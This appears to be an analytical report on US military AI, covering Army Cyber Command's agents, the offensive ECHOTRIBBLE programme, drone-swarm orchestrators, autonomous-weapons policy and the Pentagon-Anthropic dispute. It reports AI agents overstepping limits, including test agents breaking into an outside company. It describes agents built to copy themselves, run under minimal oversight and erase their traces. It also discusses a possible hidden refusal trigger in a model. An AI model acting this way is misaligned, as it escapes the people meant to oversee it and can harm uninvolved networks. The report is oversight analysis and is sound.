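| Job role | Trains for one role, to the same standard as a person | Define the role and its limits |
| Sandbox | Practises in an isolated test environment | Watch, correct mistakes and retrain it |
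| Army network | Carries out a task on the live network | Check the work before the next task |
| Unsupervised work | Repeats an approved task alone | A governance board decides whether to allow it |

No agent had reached the last stage by mid-October, according to Eubank.

The command has "purposely" avoided the leading commercial models. Eubank attributed this to the lack of rules for governing AI and to the price of tokens, the word fragments by which companies charge for their models. Avoiding these models may protect the command from a dispute with a single supplier, like the one that threatened Maven's access to Claude. But other models may be less capable, and Eubank has not publicly named the ones the agents use.

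Eubank has said that an AI agent could complete in two days work that had taken an analytics support officer six months (Ceder, 2026, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*). That is plausible for searching through records, which computers do quickly even without a language model. But Eubank did not specify the task or compare the agent's number of errors with the officer's, so the figure is weak evidence about the rest of the command's work.

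### Looser limits over time

Eubank said in August that humans were "in and on the loop", and in October that all the agents' work was "safeguarded human-in-the-loop". Usually, a person in the loop has to approve an action before it happens, whereas a person on the loop watches and can step in. Being on the loop gives much weaker control when an action takes one second and the person needs ten to notice it.

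Ceder reports that every team of agents checked in with its human team daily. If an agent does six months of an officer's work in two days, a daily check covers about three months of human work. Supervisors can't review that much line by line, so they would have to read a summary or examine a sample, and they could miss a single wrong action among thousands of correct ones.

Eubank said that the task force bases the agents' limits on what people have learned about running, defending and attacking networks, and then asks "how do we incrementally reduce the guardrails over time?" The governance board makes these decisions task by task, which is more cautious than giving an agent freedom in everything at once.

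He responds to concerns about agents escaping control by saying that the command treats each one "just like a human operator" and allows it to do "only so much". In August he said the command had not let any agent take on risk by itself. By October, he said, none had "strayed to this point", which he attributed to a "tight framework".

How reassuring that is depends on how many tasks the agents have completed. As a rule of thumb, if nothing goes wrong in *n* independent tries, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ *n*, with 95 per cent confidence. If each of the 17 elements completed one task a day in the 54 days between Eubank's August and October speeches, the total would be 918 tasks. A perfect record would still be consistent with one failure in about 300 tasks, or an agent straying every 18 days on average. The command has not published the real number of tasks. It may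 be far higher, which would make the record more impressive.

The record also comes from agents under tight limits, so it is weak evidence of what they would do with more access. The board could get better evidence by first loosening the limits in the sandbox and giving the agent chances to exceed its orders. Eubank has not said whether the task force does this.

### Project Griffin

Project Griffin is the Army's plan for agents that defend its networks. It grew out of an exercise at the Pentagon on 27 April 2026 with executives from 14 companies, according to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026). Participants discussed how agents could help fend off continuous cyberattacks during a crisis in the Indo-Pacific, according to Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026). The companies included Google,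 Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon Web Services. AFCEA reports that in the scenario an enemy launched thousands of autonomous attacks at once.

The Army then identified about 20 possible capabilities and chose three, the first of which was Griffin. Griffin's agents are meant to read data from the Army's network sensors and automatically take defensive action, according to DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (2026). Industry sent in more than 100 submissions. The Army narrowed the field to ten companies and then picked Amazon Web Services and the technology firm World Wide Technology, according to Harper's *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative* (2026). A separate unit, Task Force Secure, will run the system for Army Cyber Command.

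The Army requires the system to distinguish real threats from false alarms and to keep a "complete and automated audit trail" of every action. Both requirements matter because a defensive action can also do damage. If the agents examined a million events a day and wrongly judged one in 100,000 to be an attack, they would disconnect ten healthy computers every day. A technician can reconnect an office laptop in minutes, but if the agents cut off the server that schedules fuel deliveries during a battle, the delay could matter more than the suspected intrusion.

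The agents could also become targets. According to DefenseScoop, an Army official told companies that "a bunch of agents roaming around" would make things worse if the agents were vulnerable, because an enemy who attacked them would expose the Army too. An agent with permission to disconnect computers would be especially useful to an enemy, who could get healthy machines disconnected just by making the agent misclassify them as infected.

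### ECHOTRIBBLE

Army Cyber Command also wants to use AI agents for attack. Its programme ECHOTRIBBLE is at an early stage, and most of the public details come from documents for potential contractors, which Biddle (2026) reported on in The Intercept article *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*. In one document, the command wrote that the programme was "primarily focused" on offensive missions. The agents are supposed to move through computer networks on their own and neutralise targets, which could mean disabling a threat temporarily or permanently, or deleting it.

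According to *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Cyber Fusion Innovation Center, which runs the programme with the command's technology centre, states on its website that the tool "must operate with minimal human oversight". The Innovation Center's slides show the software copying itself to other devices on the same network. In June, 43 people from 29 organisations attended an event about the programme. Companies later submitted 65 white papers. Five companies presented their ideas in October, and the assessors chose one on 8 October. The Innovation Center has not named the chosen company.

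In the slides, the prototype was due around 23 November, about six months after the start of work. But there was still no contract in October, so the prototype is probably months behind schedule. If it takes six months from when a company is chosen, it will not be ready before April 2027.

Eubank's statement that people are in the loop for all current work is therefore compatible with a requirement for minimal oversight, since ECHOTRIBBLE was not yet part of current work. He also made it a week before The Intercept published its article. The command did not respond when The Intercept asked how it would keep the software from causing accidental damage, according to Bot Mutiny's *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026). The documents do mention one kind of control, "predefined triggers" that the Army could give the agents to determine what to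 attack and where, but they also call for "Self-Directed Behavior".

### Cyber Command's budget and the NATO exercise

US Cyber Command, which directs cyber operations across all the services, requested $138 million for "AI for Cyber Operations" in fiscal 2027, up from $5 million in fiscal 2026, according to *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role* (Matishak, 2026). The 2027 request is still only about 6 per cent of the $2.3 billion that the Pentagon requested for Maven and the Joint Fires Network. In its budget documents, the command explains that its operators need to respond to threats faster than people alone can.

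The command may struggle to spend the money coherently. Matishak quotes an unnamed official who says everyone in the command is doing "their own 'home brew' thing", and current and former officials do not know who is in charge of its AI work. Without coordination, the Army's careful board would protect only the Army's agents. A Pentagon-wide strategy might bring more order, but the version that officials previewed in September emphasised offensive operations and AI adoption, according to *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

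America's allies are also experimenting with AI agents. NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn, Estonia, held its Crossed Swords exercise from 2 to 6 November 2026. The exercise trains people in offensive cyber operations alongside the use of physical force. *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that that year's exercise introduced AI agents. Participants built, deployed and evaluated their own agents using Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for giving vetted users its cyber security models. The organisers stressed human oversight, according to *NATO uses 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month for cyber defence* (Fox and Lion, 2026). No results from the exercise are public, so it is unclear how well the agents performed.

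OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes Daybreak as a way to give "trusted defenders" AI for work such as finding flaws and testing repairs. Its use in an exercise for attackers fits this purpose better than it may seem to, because attackers and defenders both need to find flaws first. Calling a model "defensive" therefore does little to limit what it can do.

NATO's own institutions already use up to 300 billion tokens a month with these models. That figure counts both input and output, and an agent may reread the same material at every step, so it measures consumption more than useful work. Better evidence of quality comes from the European Union. Fox and Lion reports that the EU's cyber agency and its computer emergency team reviewed 27 software projects with several AI models, and that the software's maintainers confirmed 95 per cent of 88 suspected flaws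 as genuine. That is a low rate of false alarms, but the review covered source code rather than live networks, where a mistaken action can interrupt people's work.

### What current models can do

The best public measurement of how well AI models can attack computer networks comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. It has models attack simulated company networks and records how far they get without human help. Leading models have completed the attack on some of these networks.

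In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended network. A headquarters that set its agents' limits before then would have planned for weaker models.

The simulated networks are easier to attack than a real military network would be, because nobody is actively defending them and models are not penalised for setting off alerts. A watchful defender might notice an intruder and stop it. The results are also not direct evidence about Army Cyber Command's agents, because the command avoids the leading commercial models. But they suggest what an opponent's agents could do to a poorly defended network, and therefore why Eubank and Pugh want faster defences.

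An agent that is good at breaking into systems also may not stay on its task. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into an outside company, the AI platform Hugging Face.

### Spread beyond the target

Damage from a cyberattack can spread much further than its planners intended, even without AI. In 2017 Russian military hackers aimed malicious software called NotPetya at Ukraine. It spread to shipping, drug and food companies around the world and caused damage that American officials estimated at about $10 billion. Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, also reached tens of thousands of other computers. It did little harm there because its programmers had made the destructive part work only on the equipment they were targeting.

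ECHOTRIBBLE's triggers could provide a similar restriction at the target, but they may do less to limit the route an agent takes to get there. Hyrum Anderson, who runs an AI security firm, asked The Intercept whether an agent might pass through an American water utility because the enemy had hidden its control system there, "and take that down too". Many small organisations have no security specialist who would notice such an intrusion.

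An agent might also be more careful than older software, because a language model can recognise from file names that it has entered a hospital's network and leave, which a fixed program cannot do. This depends on the model's judgement, and William Marcellino of the research organisation RAND told The Intercept that current models lack the deep knowledge of the world that lets a soldier see when an action is a bad idea. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor who campaigns for a halt to AI development, called autonomous agents with orders to neutralise threats "incredibly dangerous". The Army could test these concerns by placing civilian systems along the routes through its practice networks and counting how often an agent disturbs them.

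### Espionage that looks like an attack

Spying on a network and preparing to disable it both begin with breaking into it. Suppose Chinese technicians find an American AI agent in a network that carries missile warning data. The agent may only be reading messages, but its access might also let it disable the radars. In a quiet year, their superiors would probably treat it as spying, but during a crisis over Taiwan they might conclude that an attack was about to begin, just as leaders who already expect war find a missile alarm more credible.

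This danger existed when people did all the hacking, but agents could increase it. One headquarters could run many more intrusions at once, and an agent that chose its own route might enter a sensitive network that no American officer had selected. If Beijing then used the new channel for AI incidents to ask what the agent was doing, Washington would need to know, but The Intercept reported that ECHOTRIBBLE's agents are supposed to send back as little information as possible and remove themselves when they finish. This stealth helps an operation succeed, but it could leave American officials unable to prove they had intended only to spy.

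A list of forbidden networks would help if it covered nuclear warning and command systems. But these systems can share cables and suppliers with ordinary military ones, and an agent that can't recognise which network it is in can't follow the list. A stricter rule would make the agent stop at the edge of the networks officers had named in advance. This would give up some of the speed and independence the Army wants, but an officer would have chosen each network the agent entered.

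### Permission for a class of actions

Agents act so quickly that it is hard to have a person approve every step. If each of the 17 elements proposed one action a minute, that would make 1,020 an hour. A supervisor who spent 30 seconds on each could handle 120, so the command would need nine people approving actions without a break, about as many as Task Force Lexington had in August. It is easier to approve a type of action once and let the agents repeat it any number of times without further approval. Eubank's board will do this whenever it lets an agent perform a task unsupervised. This kind of delegation also matters for military command more widely.

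A person then remains responsible for the rule but does not decide individual cases. If the rule is wrong for an unusual computer, the agent can act on that computer without anyone checking it first. Mistakes can also repeat, as with the single faulty algorithm in the Air Force's planning tests. If 17 elements run on copies of one model, they may all misread an instruction in the same way within a minute, which 17 human teams would be unlikely to do.

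That difference limits Eubank's comparison with human operators. A commentary in War on the Rocks, a website on defence policy, supports the comparison in another way, arguing that commanders should treat agents as subordinates rather than tools because agents, like subordinates, can break rules. This is a useful warning against trusting an agent as one would trust ordinary equipment, but much of what makes delegation to soldiers work, such as their fear of punishment and their knowledge of life outside the job, may have no dependable equivalent in a model.

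The board can make up for some of this by keeping each permission narrow. It could let agents disconnect any laptop that contacts an address on an approved list, but for no more than an hour and no more than 20 laptops a day. Even if every decision were wrong, technicians could undo the damage by the next morning. An order to find and neutralise threats in a foreign network has no such limit unless somebody writes one into the agent's permissions.

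## General-purpose models that direct drones

In January 2026 the Pentagon opened a $100 million competition for software that turns plain-English orders into instructions for many drones at once. At least two entries planned to use OpenAI's technology for part of this work. An officer who orders a group of drones to guard a road approves a class of actions in advance, without knowing which vehicles will turn up, much as Army Cyber Command's board will when it lets agents repeat a task unsupervised.

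### Two kinds of software

The phrase "AI drone" covers two different kinds of software. One runs on the drone and keeps the aircraft level, follows a route or keeps a camera locked on a truck. The other, often called an orchestrator, takes a commander's written or spoken instructions and works out which drones should do what.

| | Software on the drone | Model that directs the group |
|---|---|---|
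| Input | Camera images and motion sensors | An order, a map and a list of available drones |
| Output | Steering commands, labels, a target lock | A plan, with a task for each drone |
| Time for one result | A fraction of a second | Often several seconds |
| Typical error | It labels a tractor as a tank | It treats "stop the convoy" as an order to attack |

A drone flying at 100 km/h covers about 28 metres in a second. A tracker that updates 30 times a second gets a new picture about every metre, but a language model that takes two seconds to answer would leave the drone without guidance for 56 metres. Such a model could choose which drone should watch a bridge, but it is far too slow to guide a drone into a moving truck.

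Newer models make this distinction less clear. Flaherty's *Swarm control* describes Fury, an orchestrator from the American company Scout AI. It uses a vision-language-action model, which takes video and a written instruction and directly outputs a robot's actions. But Fury sends its instructions through each vehicle's existing interface and leaves the flight controller unchanged, so conventional software still keeps the drone in the air.

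### The Pentagon's competition

The Defense Innovation Unit launched the competition on 13 January 2026 with the US Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. The group continues an earlier effort to buy thousands of cheap drones. Ukrainian units assign a soldier to each drone, but Pentagon commanders cannot spare that many people, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* (2026).

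Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) describes software that must accept orders by voice, text or touch and work with vehicles from any maker. According to the guidance to companies described in Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’*, a soldier without special training should be able to say "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left" and have five vehicles form a diagonal line. The software has to work with an unreliable radio link and may eventually have to run without a cloud connection.

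Lt. Gen. Frank Donovan, the warfare group's director, said that the human must always clearly understand what the system is doing and why, but nobody can meet that standard while the radio is down. The guidance is more realistic because it requires the display to show the true state of communications, "preventing false assumptions of control".

The competition has five phases, which were supposed to take six months in total, and companies must pass each phase to go on to the next. The first involves only software, and real vehicles come later. The competition begins as an exercise in moving drones but ends close to the use of weapons. Its last phases cover "target-related awareness and sharing" and finally "launch to termination", according to NDTV's *Anthropic Made Pitch In Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud*, which carries a Bloomberg article.

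Most public information about the entrants comes from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg. The Pentagon selected Palantir, a joint entry from SpaceX and xAI, and two entries that list OpenAI as a partner, one of them led by the vehicle software company Applied Intuition. It also selected Google, which withdrew on 11 February. Google officially cited a lack of "resourcing", but records reviewed by Bloomberg and described in UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest* show that the decision followed an internal ethics review.

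OpenAI's role in a US drone swarm trial is limited to translating spoken commands into digital instructions, two people told Bloomberg for *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026). They said it does not include flying the swarm, integrating weapons or targeting. SpaceX and xAI are reportedly working together on the whole system. Several defence officials want generative AI to be used only for translation and not to control the drones' behaviour, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*.

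Anthropic, then in a dispute with the Pentagon over its refusal to support fully autonomous weapons, also applied but was not selected. It proposed to have Claude translate a commander's intent into instructions and coordinate the drones, but not choose targets. One person told Bloomberg that the company saw no conflict with its policy because a human could still monitor the system and stop it. A human can do this only while the radio link to the drones is working.

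No results are public. According to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), the Pentagon announced on 19 November that the programme had "advanced" and promised to publish results when the competition ends, but it did not name a winner or report a test. The programme has therefore run several months past its original schedule.

### One spoken order

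Another sample order in the guidance tells drones to "hold position, conserve battery, and wait for further tasking" unless a threat crosses a line called Bravo. Suppose a lieutenant gives this order aloud to five small helicopter drones, two of them armed.

Speech recognition turns the sound into text. If it gets 99 per cent of words right, a 20-word order will contain at least one error about 18 per cent of the time. Most errors do no harm, but "drones one to five" can become "drones one, two, five", which leaves two drones without orders. The lieutenant could catch this by reading the text on a screen, but a spoken read-back would suit troops better because, as Breaking Defense points out, they want voice control partly to keep their eyes on their surroundings.

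The language model then has to interpret the text of the order, which doesn't define a threat or specify whether the drones should report one, follow it, retreat or attack. If the model fills the gap with "attack", it has added a decision that the lieutenant never made. The software could prevent this by requiring an explicit action after every "unless" and asking the lieutenant when there is none. But the orchestrator is also supposed to adapt its plan without stopping to ask for new instructions. A test that penalises every request for instructions would favour models that guess.

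Dividing the order into tasks is also difficult because "hold position" conflicts with "conserve battery". A helicopter drone uses a lot of power just to hover. If the model lands all five drones to save power, none may be able to see Line Bravo. Landing four and keeping one in the air is probably what the lieutenant wanted. MIT Lincoln Laboratory has built a prototype in which a team of language-model agents plans missions, including flight paths. A map showing where each drone will be would let the lieutenant spot a bad plan quickly.

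The software then assigns a drone to each task. Choosing the one with the fullest battery as the lookout seems sensible, but if that drone is armed, it could act on a wrong guess about the word "threat" by using its weapon. *Drone-Megaddon 2026*, a design proposal, limits its language model to an existing set of commands and has the software validate each one. This check can reject an order to a nonexistent drone, but it will pass a valid command that nobody wanted. The lieutenant could guard against that by keeping the weapons locked until he releases them separately.

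Fury submits its plan for approval before carrying it out. This is the lieutenant's best chance to stop a mistake, but it depends on how the software words the plan. He can see what the model guessed he meant if the screen reads "when a vehicle crosses Line Bravo, drones 2 and 4 will attack it". If the screen repeats his own sentence about Line Bravo, the plan will look right even if the model misinterpreted him.

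Once the drones are at work, a recognition error can mislead the language model, as it could in Maven. If the lookout drone labels a tractor as an armoured vehicle, the lieutenant can call off the attack only if he notices the error in time. Fury also redirects other vehicles when one finds the target, and Flaherty does not specify whether a changed plan needs fresh approval. If it does not, the drones will be following a plan that the lieutenant has not approved.

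When the radio link fails, the drones can only follow the instructions they already have. A drone flying at 60 km/h covers 1.5 kilometres in 90 seconds, and an order to cancel won't reach it. The lieutenant can control the drones only through limits he set beforehand, such as a boundary, a time after which they return, or a rule that they cannot attack without a working link.

A drone's silence can also be hard to interpret. Maritime Magazines' *Team Players* describes a fictional underwater battle in which an armed drone acknowledges its order, attacks and is not heard from again. Another drone reports the attack to the watch officer. Without that report, the officer could not have known whether the silence meant a successful attack or a broken radio.

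### Onboard autonomy in Ukraine and Russia

Jamming is the main reason both sides in Ukraine have put more software on their drones. A small attack drone often loses its signal in the last few hundred metres, as it descends behind trees and buildings. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks a target on the video, and a computer on the drone tracks the image and steers the rest of the way. In March 2025 Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated that removing the need for constant manual control could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At the midpoints of these ranges, a unit would need between one and two drones per hit instead of about seven.

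These systems have spread well beyond trials. In 2025 the software company Auterion agreed to supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits under a Pentagon contract. The Russian and Ukrainian armies also counter jamming without autonomy, by flying large numbers of drones on long fibre-optic cables that carry the pilot's commands without radio.

Coordination between drones is rarer. In September 2025, The Wall Street Journal described Ukrainian units using software from the company Swarmer, typically with one reconnaissance drone and two small bombers. Soldiers chose the target area, and the drones coordinated among themselves when each would drop its bombs. A mission took three people instead of nine. The Pentagon wants something similar from its competition, but the soldiers set up their missions on a map, and nothing in the account suggests that the software uses a language model.

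Russia appears to have given some of its drones more autonomy. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence published an analysis of the V2U, a Russian attack drone that it said could search for and select targets on its own. The drone carries an Nvidia computer module and can navigate by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the terrain. Ukrainian intelligence had captured parts to examine, so its account of the hardware is fairly reliable, but it is much less certain how often the drone chooses its own target.

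The documented functions are recognition, tracking, navigation and coordination, and narrow software can do all of them. Ukraine's investment in 2026 has also gone towards functions of this kind. In January it opened a secure data service, built with Palantir, where developers can train software on battlefield recordings, at first to detect and intercept enemy drones. Language models have helped Ukrainians sort reports and intercepted conversations away from the front, but there is no solid public evidence that either side uses a general-purpose model to fly attack drones or direct them in combat. The computer modules are not evidence either way, because a module that runs an image recogniser may also have room for a small language model.

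### Models on forward units' own hardware

A platoon whose link is jammed cannot use an orchestrator in a distant data centre. Running a model locally takes memory in proportion to its number of parameters. Models are commonly compressed to half a byte per parameter, so a model with 10 billion parameters needs about 5 gigabytes and one with 100 billion needs about 50. A good laptop can hold the smaller model, but the larger one requires a computer with much more memory.

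Scout AI told Wired in February 2026 that a model with more than 100 billion parameters interprets the commander's order, running either in a secure cloud or on a disconnected computer at the site. That model passes tasks to models with about 10 billion parameters on the vehicles, which direct the lower-level control software. In the company's demonstration, an operator ordered the system to send a ground vehicle to a checkpoint and use two drones to destroy a blue truck near an airfield.

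According to Scout AI (2026), this demonstration in central California used real hardware and no scripted control. It shows that the whole chain can work outdoors. But a film of one success does not give a failure rate, and a blue truck in an empty landscape is an easy target to describe. A harder test would use three similar trucks, one of them civilian.

Other tests have measured knowledge instead of control. In October 2025, EdgeRunner AI reported results for a 20-billion-parameter model it had adapted from one of OpenAI's open models, using 1.6 million records of military text. On tests of combat, medical, cyber and general military tasks, the model matched or beat GPT-5 in most settings. This is good evidence that a small model can answer a soldier's questions without a network, but the company wrote the tests itself, and they did not involve giving orders to vehicles.

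The US military is also trying such tools in the field. *How a former Marine is rewriting the future of battlefield AI* (Tucker, 2026) describes a pilot programme in the Pacific to get advanced tools to forward units. Local models keep working when the network fails and send nothing over the radio that an enemy could intercept. But small models generally interpret unusual instructions less reliably than large ones, and a unit would depend on them most when it could not reach anyone to check the result.

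### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. It requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human to approve every shot. In a 2018 paper for talks at the United Nations, the American government explained that what is "appropriate" can vary with the situation. People can exercise judgement by deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, without manually controlling each attack. Defense One makes the same distinction, describing the policy as subordinating drones to a human, "or at least to human judgment".

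The directive distinguishes weapons mainly by whether an operator or the weapon selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, though it may find its own way to them. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further action by an operator.

Autonomous weapons normally need approval from senior officials twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. When the drone competition opened, Emil Michael was both under secretary for research and engineering and acting director of the Defense Innovation Unit, which was running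 the competition. If an entry had needed the first review then, he would have helped judge his own unit's project.

Weapons exempt from this review include semi-autonomous weapons and supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need. All these weapons must still meet the directive's general rules on realistic testing and lawful use.

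The current version dates from January 2023. It was still in force at the end of February 2026, when OpenAI's new contract with the Pentagon cited it by date, and no replacement is publicly known. The Pentagon can change it without a vote in Congress, but a 2023 law requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change.

### Where task-assigning software may fall outside it

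The directive does not apply to unarmed vehicles or to systems that are not weapons, so it does not cover a model that only divides up reconnaissance tasks. With armed drones, the wording of an order can determine which rules apply.

| Order to the orchestrator | Who selects the target | Probable status |
|---|---|---|
| "Watch Line Bravo and report" (unarmed drones) | Nobody | Outside the directive |
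| "Attack the truck I have marked" | The operator | Semi-autonomous, no senior review |
| "Attack those three tanks" | The operator, as a specific group | Semi-autonomous, no senior review |
| "Attack any threat that crosses Line Bravo" | The software | Autonomous, senior review unless exempt |

Two descriptions of a Pentagon experiment on 8 January could put the same drone swarm in different categories under the directive. The experiment was part of Swarm Forge, a separate programme that in June chose 25 companies for its second event (Jamison, 2026, *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative*). One drone led three others, which struck three simulated tanks almost simultaneously. The narrator of the Pentagon's video said the lead drone would "identify what needs to be hit". Auterion, whose software coordinated the swarm, told Breaking Defense that a human operator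 had designated the targets. The swarm was autonomous if the narrator meant that the drone selected the targets, but semi-autonomous by Auterion's account.

The gap arises when different offices review the parts of a system separately. Suppose the Pentagon has already accepted an armed drone as semi-autonomous because it attacks only targets it receives from outside. The drone is then connected to an orchestrator, which receives the order about Line Bravo, decides which detections are threats and sends each drone a set of coordinates. The drone works as before. Separate reviews would not find a weapon that selects its own targets, because the drone doesn't select targets and the orchestrator is office-like software that assigns tasks and contains no weapon.

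Together, the orchestrator and the drones select and attack targets without an operator, which meets the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon. The directive refers to selection by an operator, and an operator is a person, so a model's selection should not count as an operator's. The Pentagon could also treat the orchestrator as part of the weapon system, since that term normally covers the equipment needed to use a weapon. This is the better reading, but someone has to apply it, and neither company has a strong reason to request a slower review of the combined system.

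The lieutenant selects the target if he sees each vehicle and confirms the attack, but if he approves only the general plan, the software selects the target later. An orchestrator could let users switch between these modes with one setting, so the same product might need senior review in one mode but not the other. Reviewers would have to know which modes soldiers can switch on and what the software does in each when the radio fails.

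## The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, even where the law permitted it. President Trump then ordered the whole government to stop using the company's products, and the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. Replacing Claude took about seven months, beginning the day before the war with Iran started.

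### From a contract to a ban

The best record of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin ruled on one of Anthropic's two lawsuits. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the two signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". The Pentagon had not identified these prohibitions as a security risk until March 2026.

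In autumn 2025 the two sides began negotiating over GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for generative AI. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, made "any lawful use" a compulsory term in all Pentagon AI contracts.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to get Claude without the restrictions. The act lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. Amodei publicly refused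 on 26 February.

Trump announced his order the next afternoon, a little over an hour before the deadline. He told every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth added that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. The strikes on Iran began the following day, while Claude was still part of Maven.

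Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March, relying on a four-page assessment by Emil Michael, the undersecretary who was also negotiating with the company. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### The argument over lawful use

The Pentagon mainly argues that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations go ahead. Officers answer to an elected president and to laws that Congress wrote, but a company's executives do not. Joel Thayer, a lawyer at the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), argues that a company may turn down the government's business but cannot expect to become part of military systems and also keep "a private veto over lawful operations".

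As a practical example, Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the two prohibitions. A crew facing incoming missiles could not wait for that call. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of its technology in a military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use, and there is no evidence that anyone at Anthropic tried to stop it.

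Amodei's first argument was that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake, and that Anthropic knew how its models failed. Makers of aircraft engines set operating limits for similar reasons, and air forces do not regard those limits as a veto. However, a pilot can exceed an engine's limits in an emergency without asking the manufacturer, while by Michael's account only Anthropic could have granted an exception to its limits on Claude.

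His second argument was that the law lags behind what AI can do. For example, an agency might lawfully buy location records from data brokers. Its analysts have time to follow a few hundred people, but a model could combine the records with public posts and write a profile of every adult in a city. Each step might be legal only because nobody expected an agency to be able to do this to everyone. Critics could reply that Congress, not a company, should close such gaps. But that could take years, and a company that declines to sell a service does not stop the government from buying it elsewhere.

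How much one company's refusal matters therefore depends on whether the military has another supplier. If four companies have comparable models on the classified networks, a refusal is a nuisance, but a sole supplier's terms can restrict the military almost as much as a law would. Anthropic offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, which weakens the claim that the company wanted control over operations. Even with that help, the Pentagon would not have had a tested replacement immediately.

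### Two courts, two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled on 27 August that they were unlawful. She found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising them in public and had given it no chance to respond before they acted. She also found that open disagreement over a contract does not meet the law's definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

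The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, considered the designation under a 2018 law on procurement security. Its order of 8 April left the designation in force during the case; The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces part of the order. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed financial harm to one company against the danger of courts managing the military's AI supply in wartime.

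On 25 September the court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block functions the department considered authorised (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority found "ample support" for the view that Claude was a risk in the department's systems, whether the department or its contractors had put it there (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

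The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. The California ruling bars it from punishing contractors for unrelated business with Anthropic, and holds that Trump's order to the rest of the government is unlawful. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, which was still open in mid-November.

### What the supplier can change

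Michael's assessment in March warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour in the middle of an operation. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not dispute, that once it delivers a finished model it cannot change the model, switch it off or see what officers type into it. The model stays the same until somebody replaces it. The two prohibitions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

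Government lawyers then dropped the claim about mid-operation interference and argued that Anthropic might hide a flaw in a future version, which is harder to rule out. The Pentagon and the cloud companies test each new version on prompts that resemble real tasks, but if one prompt in a million triggered a hidden refusal, a test with 10,000 random prompts would have about a 1 per cent chance of including such a prompt. At the hearing in May, Katsas called the model "unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

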